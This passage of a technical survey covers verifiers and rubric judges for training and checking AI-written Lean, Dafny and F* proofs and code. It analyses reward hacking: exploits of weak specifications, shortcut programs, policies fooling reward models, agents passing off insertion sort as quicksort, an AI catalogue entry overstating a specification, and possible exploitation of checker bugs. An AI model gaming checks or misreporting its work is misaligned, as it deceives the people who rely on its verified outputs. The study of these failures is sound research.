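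Another model, the sketch model, plans proofs that are too long to write in one go. It receives a theorem and a proof in ordinary language, and writes a series of lemmas in Lean from which the theorem follows. It leaves the lemmas unproved, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but it doesn't check that they are true or any easier to prove than the theorem. Lean would accept a sketch that restates the theorem as a lemma, or one that assumes 0 = 1.

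A judge covers this gap. A language model first looks for false lemmas, and finding one is enough to reject the sketch. The judge then considers how closely the sketch follows the original proof, how finely it divides the problem and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. It also looks for trouble from Lean's conventions, such as the rule that dividing by zero gives 0. The final reward is

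$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \ge 3,\; S_{\text{Lean}} \ge 0 \text{ and } S_{\text{judge}} \ge 0.7 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of lemmas, $S_{\text{Lean}}$ is Lean's score and $S_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score.

This design uses the rubric to separate useful plans from useless ones, which Lean's acceptance can't do. The rubric doesn't make the reward signal denser, because the design gives no partial credit. A sketch that the judge scores at 0.69 gets the same −1 as nonsense.

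In principle, a prover could test each lemma by trying to prove or refute it, and the complete system does this when it searches for a proof. For training, the developers found that having a language model look for false lemmas took less computing, so part of the rubric uses the model's judgment in place of a formal check.

The complete system solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, compared with 359 for the proof-writing model alone. This difference doesn't measure what the rubric contributes, because the complete system also writes ordinary-language proofs and searches for much longer. The main results don't include a sketch model trained on Lean's verification result alone.

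Rubrics can also grade finished Lean proofs. *ProofJudge* (2026) takes proofs that Lean accepts and evaluates whether they are good enough for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The judge can search the library, as a human reviewer would, and gives scores from 1 to 10 for the use of existing library results, the choice of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. The paper presents it as an evaluator, not a training reward. A controlled experiment could train one prover on Lean's verdict alone and another on the verdict plus these scores, then compare how many theorems each proves in the same number of attempts.

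### Choosing among software patches

For code, the best evidence comes from selecting among patches rather than training models. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a software project and write a checklist for a specific bug. The checklist covers whether a patch changes the right files, meets the request, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and is likely to run. Another model then scores each patch against the checklist without running any code.

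Two Qwen3 models each wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the rubric selected one patch per bug from each model's set. The selected patches passed the official tests on 54.2% of the bugs for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 40.6% for Qwen3-32B. A trained patch classifier did 4.0 and 3.5 points worse on the same patches. The rubric also beat tests written by an agent, which often fail to run or to separate good patches from bad ones. It could not outperform the official tests, because they define success on the benchmark.

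The rubric scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the official tests, so about 89% of the time, a patch that passes the tests gets a higher rubric score than one that fails. Removing access to the project lowered the success rate by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In 54% of these cases, the rubric identified a substantial problem, such as a patch that hides a symptom without fixing its cause. This fits Rajan's finding that test suites accept many wrong patches. In the other 46%, the objections were of little use. Sometimes the rubric required a particular fix when others would have worked, so using it as a reward would penalize good patches.

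The rubric scored finished patches from two models, neither of which had trained against it, so these results don't show how the rubric would work as a training reward. A policy trained on the score could learn to write patches that look right to a judge that never runs them. Raghavendra and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with these rubrics to future work.

### What explains the gains

The best reward in *Rubric as Reward* took its separate scores from programs, so a denser signal doesn't explain why a judge would help. The miracle-steps experiment can't isolate the effect of density, because its rubric both replaced two reward levels with eleven and rewarded the reasoning instead of the answer. Giving a reward of 1 when the judge awards full marks and 0 otherwise would separate the two effects.

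Credit for valid reasoning explains more of the miracle-steps result, since the errors that fell most were the unexplained jumps and ignored conditions that the rubrics targeted. But the rubrics were compared with a checker that reads only the last line. A properly checked Lean proof can't contain a miracle step, so the clearest advantage of rubrics over a verifier doesn't carry over to formal verification. There, a rubric has to be useful in other ways, such as judging whether a lemma is worth proving.

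Some of the largest gains are on measures that favour the rubric. Bhattarai and colleagues report a rise of 45.6 points on the judge's own score, but an average gain of 5.1 points on four outside benchmarks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that such measures can mislead: its judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they did not. Final-answer scores avoid this problem, so the gains on GPQA and IMO-AnswerBench are more credible as improvements, although there is no verifier-trained policy to compare them with.

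The measure can also favour the verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a rubric gets no credit for correctly rejecting a patch that misses the cause of a bug if the patch passes the official tests.

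## Using the verifier during the attempt and at release

A verifier can raise the number of correct programs and proofs without changing the model. A harness runs the verifier, returns its findings to the model, and withholds any output that fails. Tan tried this in two ways, first training a policy that could read Dafny's errors and retry, then building a Lean harness around a model with fixed weights.

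### What a harness does with a verifier

The simplest harness samples several candidates and keeps the first one that the verifier accepts. Each attempt starts from scratch, so a later one can repeat an earlier mistake. A repair loop instead shows the model its failed candidate along with the verifier's report. Dafny's report identifies the postcondition or loop invariant that the solver couldn't prove. Lean's also lists the open goals, which are the statements left to prove at a given point, and the facts available there. A harness can also report on the specification, as Misu and colleagues did by giving coding agents scores for specification quality.

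With repair alone, a model can spend all its attempts on small errors in a proof whose plan was never going to work. Tan's Lean harness therefore also splits hard proofs into parts. One of its successes was a program that joins two arrays. Here is a simplified version of the plan:

```
theorem concat_correct (a b : Array Int) : ConcatSpec a b (a ++ b) := by
  have size  : (a ++ b).size = a.size + b.size := by sorry
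  have left  : ∀ i, i < a.size → (a ++ b)[i]! = a[i]! := by sorry
  have right : ∀ i, i < b.size → (a ++ b)[i + a.size]! = b[i]! := by sorry
  exact ⟨size, left, right⟩
```

The three `have` lines state that the result has the right length, begins with the first array and continues with the second. The last line derives the theorem from these claims, and Lean can check that step while `sorry` stands in for the missing proofs. The harness then treats each claim as a separate problem, which a model call can prove, repair or split again. When all three pass, the harness inserts their proofs and runs Lean on the whole file, because a proof that works alone can still fail in the full file.

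Another component, the proof reviser, inspects failed attempts and decides whether to keep repairing the proof, change the plan or give up. These decisions only guide the search. The harness accepts a file only if the whole file passes Lean's check, the theorem statement is unchanged, and no `sorry` or other bypass remains.

### Four attempts at each Dafny task

For the training experiment, Tan used the filtered Dafny tasks and Qwen3-30B, a larger model than in the earlier runs. The policy had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, it received the task again with its latest program and Dafny's error report. If attempt $t$ was the first to verify, the reward was

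$$R = 0.75^{\,t-1}$$

A success therefore earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth. A failed attempt earned 0.1 if the program compiled and 0 if it didn't. The penalty was 0.1 for output in an unreadable format and 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing verification. Both the harness and the reward therefore used the verifier.

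Tan's abstract reports that multi-turn training raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The first figure is the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt per task, not a pass rate. The second is the share of held-out tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts. Tan warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns. A fairer baseline is the 30-billion-parameter model before training, which solved 5.4% of the tasks with the same four attempts and error reports.

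The feedback did little for the untrained model in that baseline. About 70% of its turns failed because the output wasn't in the required format. Training cut this to 1–2% and raised the share of turns that produced a compiling program from about 5% to 67%, but the share that produced a verified program rose only to about 10%.

The trained policy rarely used the error reports well. In 320 logged validation episodes, it succeeded 87 times on the first attempt and only 3 times on a later one, so the retries raised the success rate from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the training logs, it went on to make empty or nearly empty edits in more than half the episodes that began with a failure.

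The average number of attempts fell from 3.86 to 3.14. Tan takes this as a sign that the policy was using its repair budget more efficiently, but first-attempt successes alone would produce nearly the same average. If 28% of episodes end after one attempt and the rest use all four, the average is 3.16.

Repair did occasionally work. On a program that finds the largest element of an array, the policy's fourth attempt replaced a weak loop invariant with two facts: the value occurs in the array, and no element read so far exceeds it. Dafny could then prove the postcondition. But the training mostly taught the model to write better first drafts. The feedback may have helped it learn this, but testing that would require training a 30-billion-parameter policy with one attempt per task.

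### A Lean harness around a fixed model

The Lean experiments used GPT-5.3 Codex throughout and never changed its weights. The pilot set contained 26 tasks that an earlier baseline had failed to solve.

| Method | Tasks solved | Model calls | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with up to five repairs | 12 | 159 | $18.85 |
| Direct proof with repairs and Lean tools | 6 | 56 | – |
| One level of splitting, little repair | 7 | 4,204 | $57.59 |
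| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $97.58 |
| Recursive splitting | 11 | 5,962 | $101.65 |
| Recursive splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 | $154.15 |
| Recursive splitting and repair, tools for the parts | 17 | 3,194 | $43.51 |
| Full harness with proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 | $132.69 |

The main gain, from 46.2% to 69.2%, means 18 tasks solved instead of 12. The full harness made about 20 times as many model calls as direct repair, and Tan doesn't report how direct repair would have done with that budget. The extra calls can't fully explain the gain, though, because splitting without much repair used even more calls and solved only 7 tasks. Adding repair to that design doubled the number of tasks solved. The version with the proof reviser solved only one more task than the version without it, which used less compute, and that difference is too small to show that the reviser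 helps.

With tools for searching Lean's library and inspecting goals, the model solved half as many tasks by direct proof. Tan concludes that tools need a controller that decides when to use them. But the run with tools made about a third as many model calls, so it may have made fewer attempts. The same two methods solved 109 and 117 of 187 tasks on VERINA, a larger set of Lean programming tasks, again with fewer calls in the run with tools.

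Tan then applied the harness to 42 VERINA tasks that earlier baselines had not solved. It solved 7, at a reported cost of nearly $43 each. A second run of the baseline might also have solved some of these, since tasks selected because of earlier failures include some that the model can sometimes solve.

The approach did not transfer to Dalek-Bench, which comes from the verification of a widely used Rust cryptography library. On a sample of 30 tasks, direct repair solved 3, direct repair with tools solved 5, and the recursive harness had solved 2 in an unfinished run. These proofs depend on lemmas and conventions spread across a large project, and the harness used much of its budget on intermediate claims that did not lead to a proof.

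### The case for keeping the verifier out of the reward

Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at some set of tasks are honest successes and another 0.1% exploit a weak specification. The verifier accepts both kinds, so the share of exploits among accepted outputs is

$$\frac{0.1}{5 + 0.1} \approx 2\%$$

A harness that discards the failures leaves this share at 2%. The model's weights don't change, so it can't learn which specifications are weak.

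When a model is trained on acceptance, GRPO gives an exploit the same advantage as an honest solution in the same group. Exploits can still spread faster, because one trick may work on many tasks while each honest solution needs its own algorithm. Tan's first Dafny policy, for instance, settled on the same few lines for different problems. If exploits and honest solutions became more common by the same factor, exploits would remain 2% of accepted outputs. If training instead raised honest successes to 20% of attempts and exploits to 10%, exploits would make up a third of accepted outputs.

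GRPO also reinforces an exploit most strongly on the problems where the model is weakest. When seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes through a loophole, the eighth is the only attempt in the group that GRPO reinforces.

This argument applies only to verifiers that can accept work that misses the real goal. If the specification is right and the checks around the kernel work, there are no exploits for training to amplify, and the verifier is as safe to use in the reward as anywhere else.

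### What filtering can't do

A filter doesn't improve the model. If 5% of attempts succeed today, the same share will succeed tomorrow, and the user will still have to run the ones that fail. How much the harness helps also depends on what the model has already learned. Tan's untrained Dafny policy got only 5.4% of tasks right with the verifier's full reports, while GPT-5.3 Codex could use Lean's reports from the start. A developer who keeps the verifier out of the reward still needs another way to produce a capable model.

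Repeated attempts can also find loopholes without any training. The 2% figure holds if every task resembles every other, but real sets mix easy tasks with impossible ones. Suppose that the model solves half the tasks honestly in 10% of attempts and can never solve the other half, and that 0.1% of attempts at any task are exploits. The average rates are still 5% and 0.1%. Now let the harness try each task up to 1,000 times and release the first output that passes. It will almost always release something for a solvable task, and about 1% of those outputs will be exploits. For an impossible task, the chance of releasing an exploit is

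$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Across the whole set, about 39% of released outputs would be exploits, even though the model never changed. An output that passes only after hundreds of failures therefore warrants closer inspection than one that passes on the second try. Repair could make the problem worse than calculated here, because the model can use each error report to learn what still prevents acceptance.

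Training a model on the outputs that pass makes the filter a reward again, because acceptance then decides what the model learns. Tan proposes this kind of training on the harness's records, which show when to split a proof, which tool to call and how to repair an error. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 39% of the training examples would teach the model to exploit specifications. Rajan's audit found wrong patches among attempts that had passed their tests and entered a coding model's training data, which suggests that this contamination happens in practice. A further check not used in the search could remove some of the exploits before training.

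### Rubrics, templates and audits in F*

The F* project has built a working method around using the verifier during the attempt. F* is a programming language with built-in proofs, and its extension Pulse handles programs that modify memory. In spring 2025, the F* developers were training models by reinforcement learning on more than a million lines of F* and Pulse. Swamy (2026) recalls in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* that the training helped, but the models still couldn't do the job, so the team set the work aside.

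In early 2026, Swamy returned to the problem using Claude Opus 4.6 in a general coding agent that could run the F* checker. Over several weeks, agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for 52 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. Swamy gave instructions in English and wrote no F*.

This is weak evidence that using a verifier in a harness works better than using it as a reward, because the model changed too. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the breakthrough to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available in coding agents. Reinforcement learning may well have contributed to those models' abilities.

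F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* organizes the work around three things that people supply:

- A rubric is a standard for assessing the agent's output. Unlike the rubrics that judges score, it is ideally a formal statement that the checker can decide by itself.
- A template shows the agent what a good solution looks like, for example through existing proofs or the right settings for the checker.
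- An audit looks for problems that the rubric can't express, through tests, code review or performance measurements.

One small task is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The rubric is the statement of that lemma, and F* will accept any valid proof. The template can include a setting that turns unproved assumptions into errors. An auditor checks whether the agent changed any definitions. If `rev` simply returned its input, the lemma would still be true but useless. The auditor can rule this out by having the agent prove that `rev [1;2;3]` equals `[3;2;1]`.

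The textbook project needed a much larger audit of this kind. Nobody has to read its proofs, but Swamy estimated that people had to read about 5,000 lines of specification. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) had agents write a small example for each algorithm and then prove, from the specification alone, that the algorithm gives the expected result. The proof fails if the specification is too weak.

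The tests exposed gaps in 8 of the 52 specifications. The specification for inserting an item into a hash table allowed the program to report failure every time, even when the table had space. The specification for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, constrained little more than the sizes and boundary values of the output arrays. An AI had earlier written in a catalogue of the project that this specification proved that the result connects the whole network. After several rounds of repair, the agents could prove that the algorithm gives the right answer on a triangle with sides of 1, 2 and 3.

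The other 44 specifications passed, but Swamy and Lahiri caution that such small examples can miss gaps. An agent could also fit a specification to its test, for instance by describing a sorting program's behaviour only on lists of three numbers. They haven't seen this happen, but they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding those tests from the agents that write the proofs.

Better rubrics can shorten the audit. The agents had given four sorting algorithms four slightly different specifications, each of which a person would have to read. F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics* replaces them with one specification that also limits the number of comparisons. Each algorithm receives a comparison function that adds 1 to a counter with each call. The algorithm has no other way to compare elements and can't lower the counter, so every comparison is counted. The reviewer reads the shared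 specification once and then only each algorithm's bound, such as at most $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for a list of length $n$.

Insertion sort and quicksort have the same formal specification, so the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. The F* developers report that agents have passed off insertion sort as quicksort, and they know of no remedy except reading the code. Evidently, a model can meet a specification in a way its user didn't intend even when the verifier isn't part of the reward.

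### Lean-checked mathematics in late 2026

The most prominent recent successes of proof checkers came from using them at release. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model on hundreds of open mathematical problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more Lean versions would follow. It gives the average compute per result but doesn't describe how the model was trained. The release therefore shows how Lean can certify finished proofs, but it provides no evidence about the effects of using Lean's checks as a training reward.

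*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. Four days after publication, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. The retracted papers had a sign error and no Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

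Buzzard also found that the presence of Lean code can mislead. By November, 290 results had Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a release check that tested only whether Lean accepts the file would have passed all of these files.

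Buzzard's post proposes asking whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is really that statement, and whether the proof could depend on a bug in Lean's kernel. The first question can be the hardest. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which lacked the necessary definitions. A reader can't check that much code at a glance, even if the final theorem looks short.

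The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that no paper accompanied it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after the release.

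The statement was easy to get right because it was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. The community put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the compilation of all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

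Several separately written proof checkers also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had found a number of such bugs that year, raising the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a formally verified checker in response to the worry. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

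Lean must have helped during the attempt too, since nobody could write 17 million lines of working Lean without running it along the way. The work also took a lot of human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge spent months directing Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Torres adds that the checks certify the proof but don't explain it.

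Checks at release can be far more thorough than checks in training. Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile another AI-written proof, this one of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Kim and Yun trained Lean provers, they allowed 15 seconds per check. Many experts can also examine the statement of one famous theorem, while almost nobody reads the thousands of statements used in a training run.

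Even a thorough check covers only the theorem being checked. In December 2026, OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean verified the existence of one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper, so it confirms that paper's conclusion but not its argument, which mathematicians still have to check.

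## Rewards that combine a verifier with a rubric

A developer who uses both a verifier and a rubric has to decide what happens when they disagree. Here is a made-up case. The task is to sort a list of numbers in Dafny, but the specification only requires the result to be in order, not to contain the same numbers as the input. The policy writes two programs:

- The shortcut returns an empty list. An empty list is in order, so Dafny accepts the program.
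- The near miss is a correct sorting program without a loop invariant that Dafny needs, so the proof fails.

A rubric about the intended task has five criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Shortcut | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop has the invariants it needs | yes (no loops) | no |
| The result contains every number in the input | no | yes |
| Repeated numbers appear as often as in the input | no | yes |
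| The program compares numbers from the input | no | yes |
| A comment explains the method | no | yes |
| **Rubric score** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let $V$ be 1 if Dafny accepts the program and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S$ be the rubric score. A weighted sum adds the two, and a gate counts the rubric score only if the verifier passes:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = aV + (1-a)S \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = V \cdot S$$

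A per-criterion design uses the verifier for some criteria and a judge for the others. Here $s_j$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, and $m$ is 0 if the program fails an essential criterion and 1 otherwise:

$$R_{\text{criterion}} = m \sum_j w_j s_j$$

A filter applies a rubric to the tasks before training. A judge gives each task $x$ a score $q(x)$, and the policy trains only on tasks whose score reaches a threshold. The reward is $V$ alone.

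| Design | Shortcut | Near miss | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $a = 0.5$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | shortcut |
| Sum, $a = 0.25$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | near miss |
| Gate | 0.2 | 0 | shortcut |
| Per criterion, keeping every number essential | 0 | 0.8 | near miss |
| Filter that removes the task | – | – | neither |
| Filter that misses the fault | 1 | 0 | shortcut |

Under the sum, the two programs get the same reward at $a = 0.375$. Above 0.5, any program that passes the verifier gets a higher reward than any that fails, so the policy learns to return empty lists. With a low $a$, it learns to sort, but it could also learn to write plausible programs that never pass the verifier. The right value of $a$ depends on how good the specification is, which varies from task to task, but $a$ is usually fixed for the whole run.

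The gate gives the shortcut a low reward, but GRPO's normalization may remove this penalty. If the shortcut is the only program in a group of eight that passes, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a perfect program would get in its place. The rubric helps only if the group also contains an honest solution. If that solution scores 0.9, its advantage is 2.58 and the shortcut's is 0.21, whereas the verifier alone would give each of them 1.73. A stricter gate could require a minimum rubric score, as *Seed-Prover 1.5* does for its proof sketches. With a minimum of 0.7, both programs would get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

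In the per-criterion design, Dafny can check the criterion about loops, a test program can check the two criteria about the list's contents, and a judge can grade the rest. The near miss then earns reward for sorting correctly. If the developer also made the loop criterion essential, the near miss would get 0 too.

### Sums and score bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of combining an answer checker with a graded score in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. The score came from a reward model for mathematics, not from a rubric, but combining it with a checker poses the same problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check.

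Their own method puts the reward model's scores in two bands. Answers that the checker rejects get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers it accepts get one between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model's score only determines where an answer falls within its band. An optional step gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

| Reward | Four benchmarks with checkable answers (%) | HardVerify-Math (%) |
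|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, 10% checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Bands | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Bands with reweighting | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best sum barely outperformed the checker alone, while the bands clearly outperformed both. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, and a language model grades the answers, so small differences in that column mean little.

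Most of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. When Tao and colleagues graded only those and gave every correct answer the same reward, the average on the four benchmarks was still 61.4%. This is consistent with how GRPO normalizes rewards. If every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the narrow band of rewards the same spread as in any other group, and the reward model's scores alone determine what the policy learns.

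Relying on a reward model is risky if the policy can fool it. Tao and colleagues trained a policy on the reward model alone, using problems with answers that the checker couldn't read. The policy's average score from the reward model rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to below 20%. Still, in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge of reasoning steps led to reward hacking when it supplied the whole reward, but not when it scored only groups in which every answer had failed.

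The bands would not help in the sorting example. As the only accepted program, the shortcut would get 0.95, and the near miss would get at most 0.05. Like the gate, bands depend on the verifier being right about which outputs are better.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports that a reward combining a rubric-based judge with a simple rule about length beat an answer checker by 3.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Adding the rule improved the result by 4.7%, so the judge alone must have done slightly worse than the checker.

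### A Lean gate on majority answers

A proof check can also replace the answer key. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving the training software the answers. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate, so the policy's own vote takes the place of a rubric. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every response with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

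The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Model | Answer key | Proof gate | Judge | Majority vote, no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.56 | 35.40 | 33.98 | 32.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.53 | 31.85 | 30.88 | 30.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 43.90 | 41.61 | 41.42 |

The gate nearly matched the answer key for Qwen3-1.7B and equalled or slightly beat it for the other two models. Of the answers the gate accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the gate's errors to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean.

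The gate also needs a rule for groups in which Lean finds no proof. Giving every response zero reward wastes those groups, and lowered the average for Qwen3-1.7B to 33.48. Chen and colleagues instead give the unproved majority answer slightly less than zero and reward the more popular of the remaining answers. If a group has five responses of 12, two of 15 and one of 9, their formula gives advantages of about −0.03 to each 12, 1.20 to each 15 and −2.26 to the 9. The policy therefore moves towards the second most popular answer, although nothing shows it is correct.

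These scores are uncertain. In one variant, the majority answer earned the reward even when Lean found no proof. By the published formula, this variant gives exactly the same rewards as majority voting without Lean, yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.16 with it and 41.42 with plain majority voting. Unless the software differed in some undescribed way, two runs with the same reward can end seven points apart, at least when training is unstable. A gap of 0.16 points is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the gate's lead of one to two points over the judge is tentative, although it appears for all three models.

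A gate also works only if the policy sometimes passes it. In *JURY-RL*, the policy only had to propose an answer, and other software wrote the proof. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* reports a test in which the policy had to write complete Lean proofs itself. The policy earned the reward on only 13.77% of the problems in one set and 4.35% in another, and its final answers got worse.

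An unreliable verifier may work better for weighting answers than for filtering them. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based verifier that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Using its verdicts to weight the policy's votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made training worse.

### A verifier for some criteria and a judge for the rest

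A program can often check only some parts of an answer to a question about an image. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore choose how to score each criterion. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

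The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of the one in the response. Neither model sees the image, because a model that could work out the answer from the image might credit a response that never gave the answer.

Yu and colleagues also mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward falls to 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. So good explanations can't make up for a wrong answer, though they could under the plain weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used for medical answers.

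They compared this reward with RLVR by training Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads images and text, on three datasets. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training data | RLVR | Robust rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons with a verifier-trained policy, and the rubric-trained policy scored higher on all three datasets. But the researchers picked the best checkpoint of every run using the same 15 benchmarks, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Frontier models wrote the rubrics, so rubric training also gave the policy information that wasn't in the answer key. Because the method changes several things at once, it's unclear how much the essential criteria contributed.

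In a separate test, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 deliberately bad responses and scored them with and without the program to measure what it adds to the judge. The program lowered the false positive rate from 15.1% to 11.5% on responses that never gave a final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on responses written to fool the scorer. On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% either way. The improvement is modest, probably because a language model still has to extract the value, and a policy can fool that model.

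The same division could work for web pages, with a program testing the forms in a browser and a judge scoring the design. *The Verification Horizon* found that a detailed rubric brought a judge's scores closer to people's, but that the judge couldn't reliably tell from the source code whether a form rejects invalid input.

### Criteria compiled into code

Programs can check some rubric criteria without a judge. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem of at least 350 words, a one-line program can count the words reliably, while a judge may miscount. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) added such programs to a rubric and tested how well the combination recognized better answers on the RewardBench v2 benchmark. The score rose only from 77.0 to 77.8, and almost all the gain came from one of the six categories, which improved from 54.4 to 59.6. Adding a judge's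 overall rating to the rubric helped much more, raising the score to 84.7.

*Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) turns the whole rubric into code. A coding model reads the rubric for each prompt and writes Python functions that score the answers, so training doesn't use a judge. On creative writing, the resulting policy scored 70.05, compared with 72.72 for one trained with a judge, but training ran more than twice as fast. Scoring each sample on one of nine criteria, chosen at random, led to about the same final performance as scoring it on all nine.

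Chauhan doubts that code can capture qualities such as emotional resonance, and notes that nobody has tested the method in medicine or law. Chauhan also calls the compiled scripts impossible to hack, which is too strong. A script that looks for emotional words will reward a list of them every time, and consistent errors like this are the easiest for a policy to exploit. Compiling a criterion is safe only when the code measures the quality itself, such as a poem's length, rather than a sign of it.

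### Filtering tasks before training

A filter needs far fewer judgments than a rubric reward. Tan's filter for weak specifications scored each of 2,334 tasks once, whereas a judge used as the reward in the first training run would have scored about 200,000 outputs.

Some weak specifications will still pass the filter. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks have a weak specification, and the judge removes 80% of those tasks and 10% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 4 weak tasks and 72 sound ones, so about 5% of the remaining tasks still reward shortcuts.

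It is still unclear how well judges can recognize weak specifications. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests this skill on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of which don't match the mathematics they are supposed to express. Results varied across the six models tested and with the prompt, and some models didn't always return a valid verdict. The benchmark doesn't check whether a model that gives the right verdict has found the fault.

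Rubrics can also be used to filter questions by difficulty. Before training, Yu and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times and kept only questions on which at least one answer failed an essential criterion. This cut one dataset from 38,870 questions to 9,551. The filter removes questions that give GRPO little to learn from, but it may keep badly specified ones, since an answer can fail because the criterion is wrong.

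### Judging proofs that already pass

When the specification is sound, a rubric can still rank the proofs that Lean accepts. *ProofJudge*, for example, scores them on five dimensions of proof quality. It tests its judge on 218 declarations that reviewers sent back for changes before accepting them into Mathlib. The judge scores the first and final versions separately, with no indication that another version exists. A higher score for the final version counts as agreement with the reviewers.

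| Judge | Agreement with reviewers (%) | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8 | $1.392 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2 | $0.186 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2 | $0.140 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3 | $0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7 | $0.136 |
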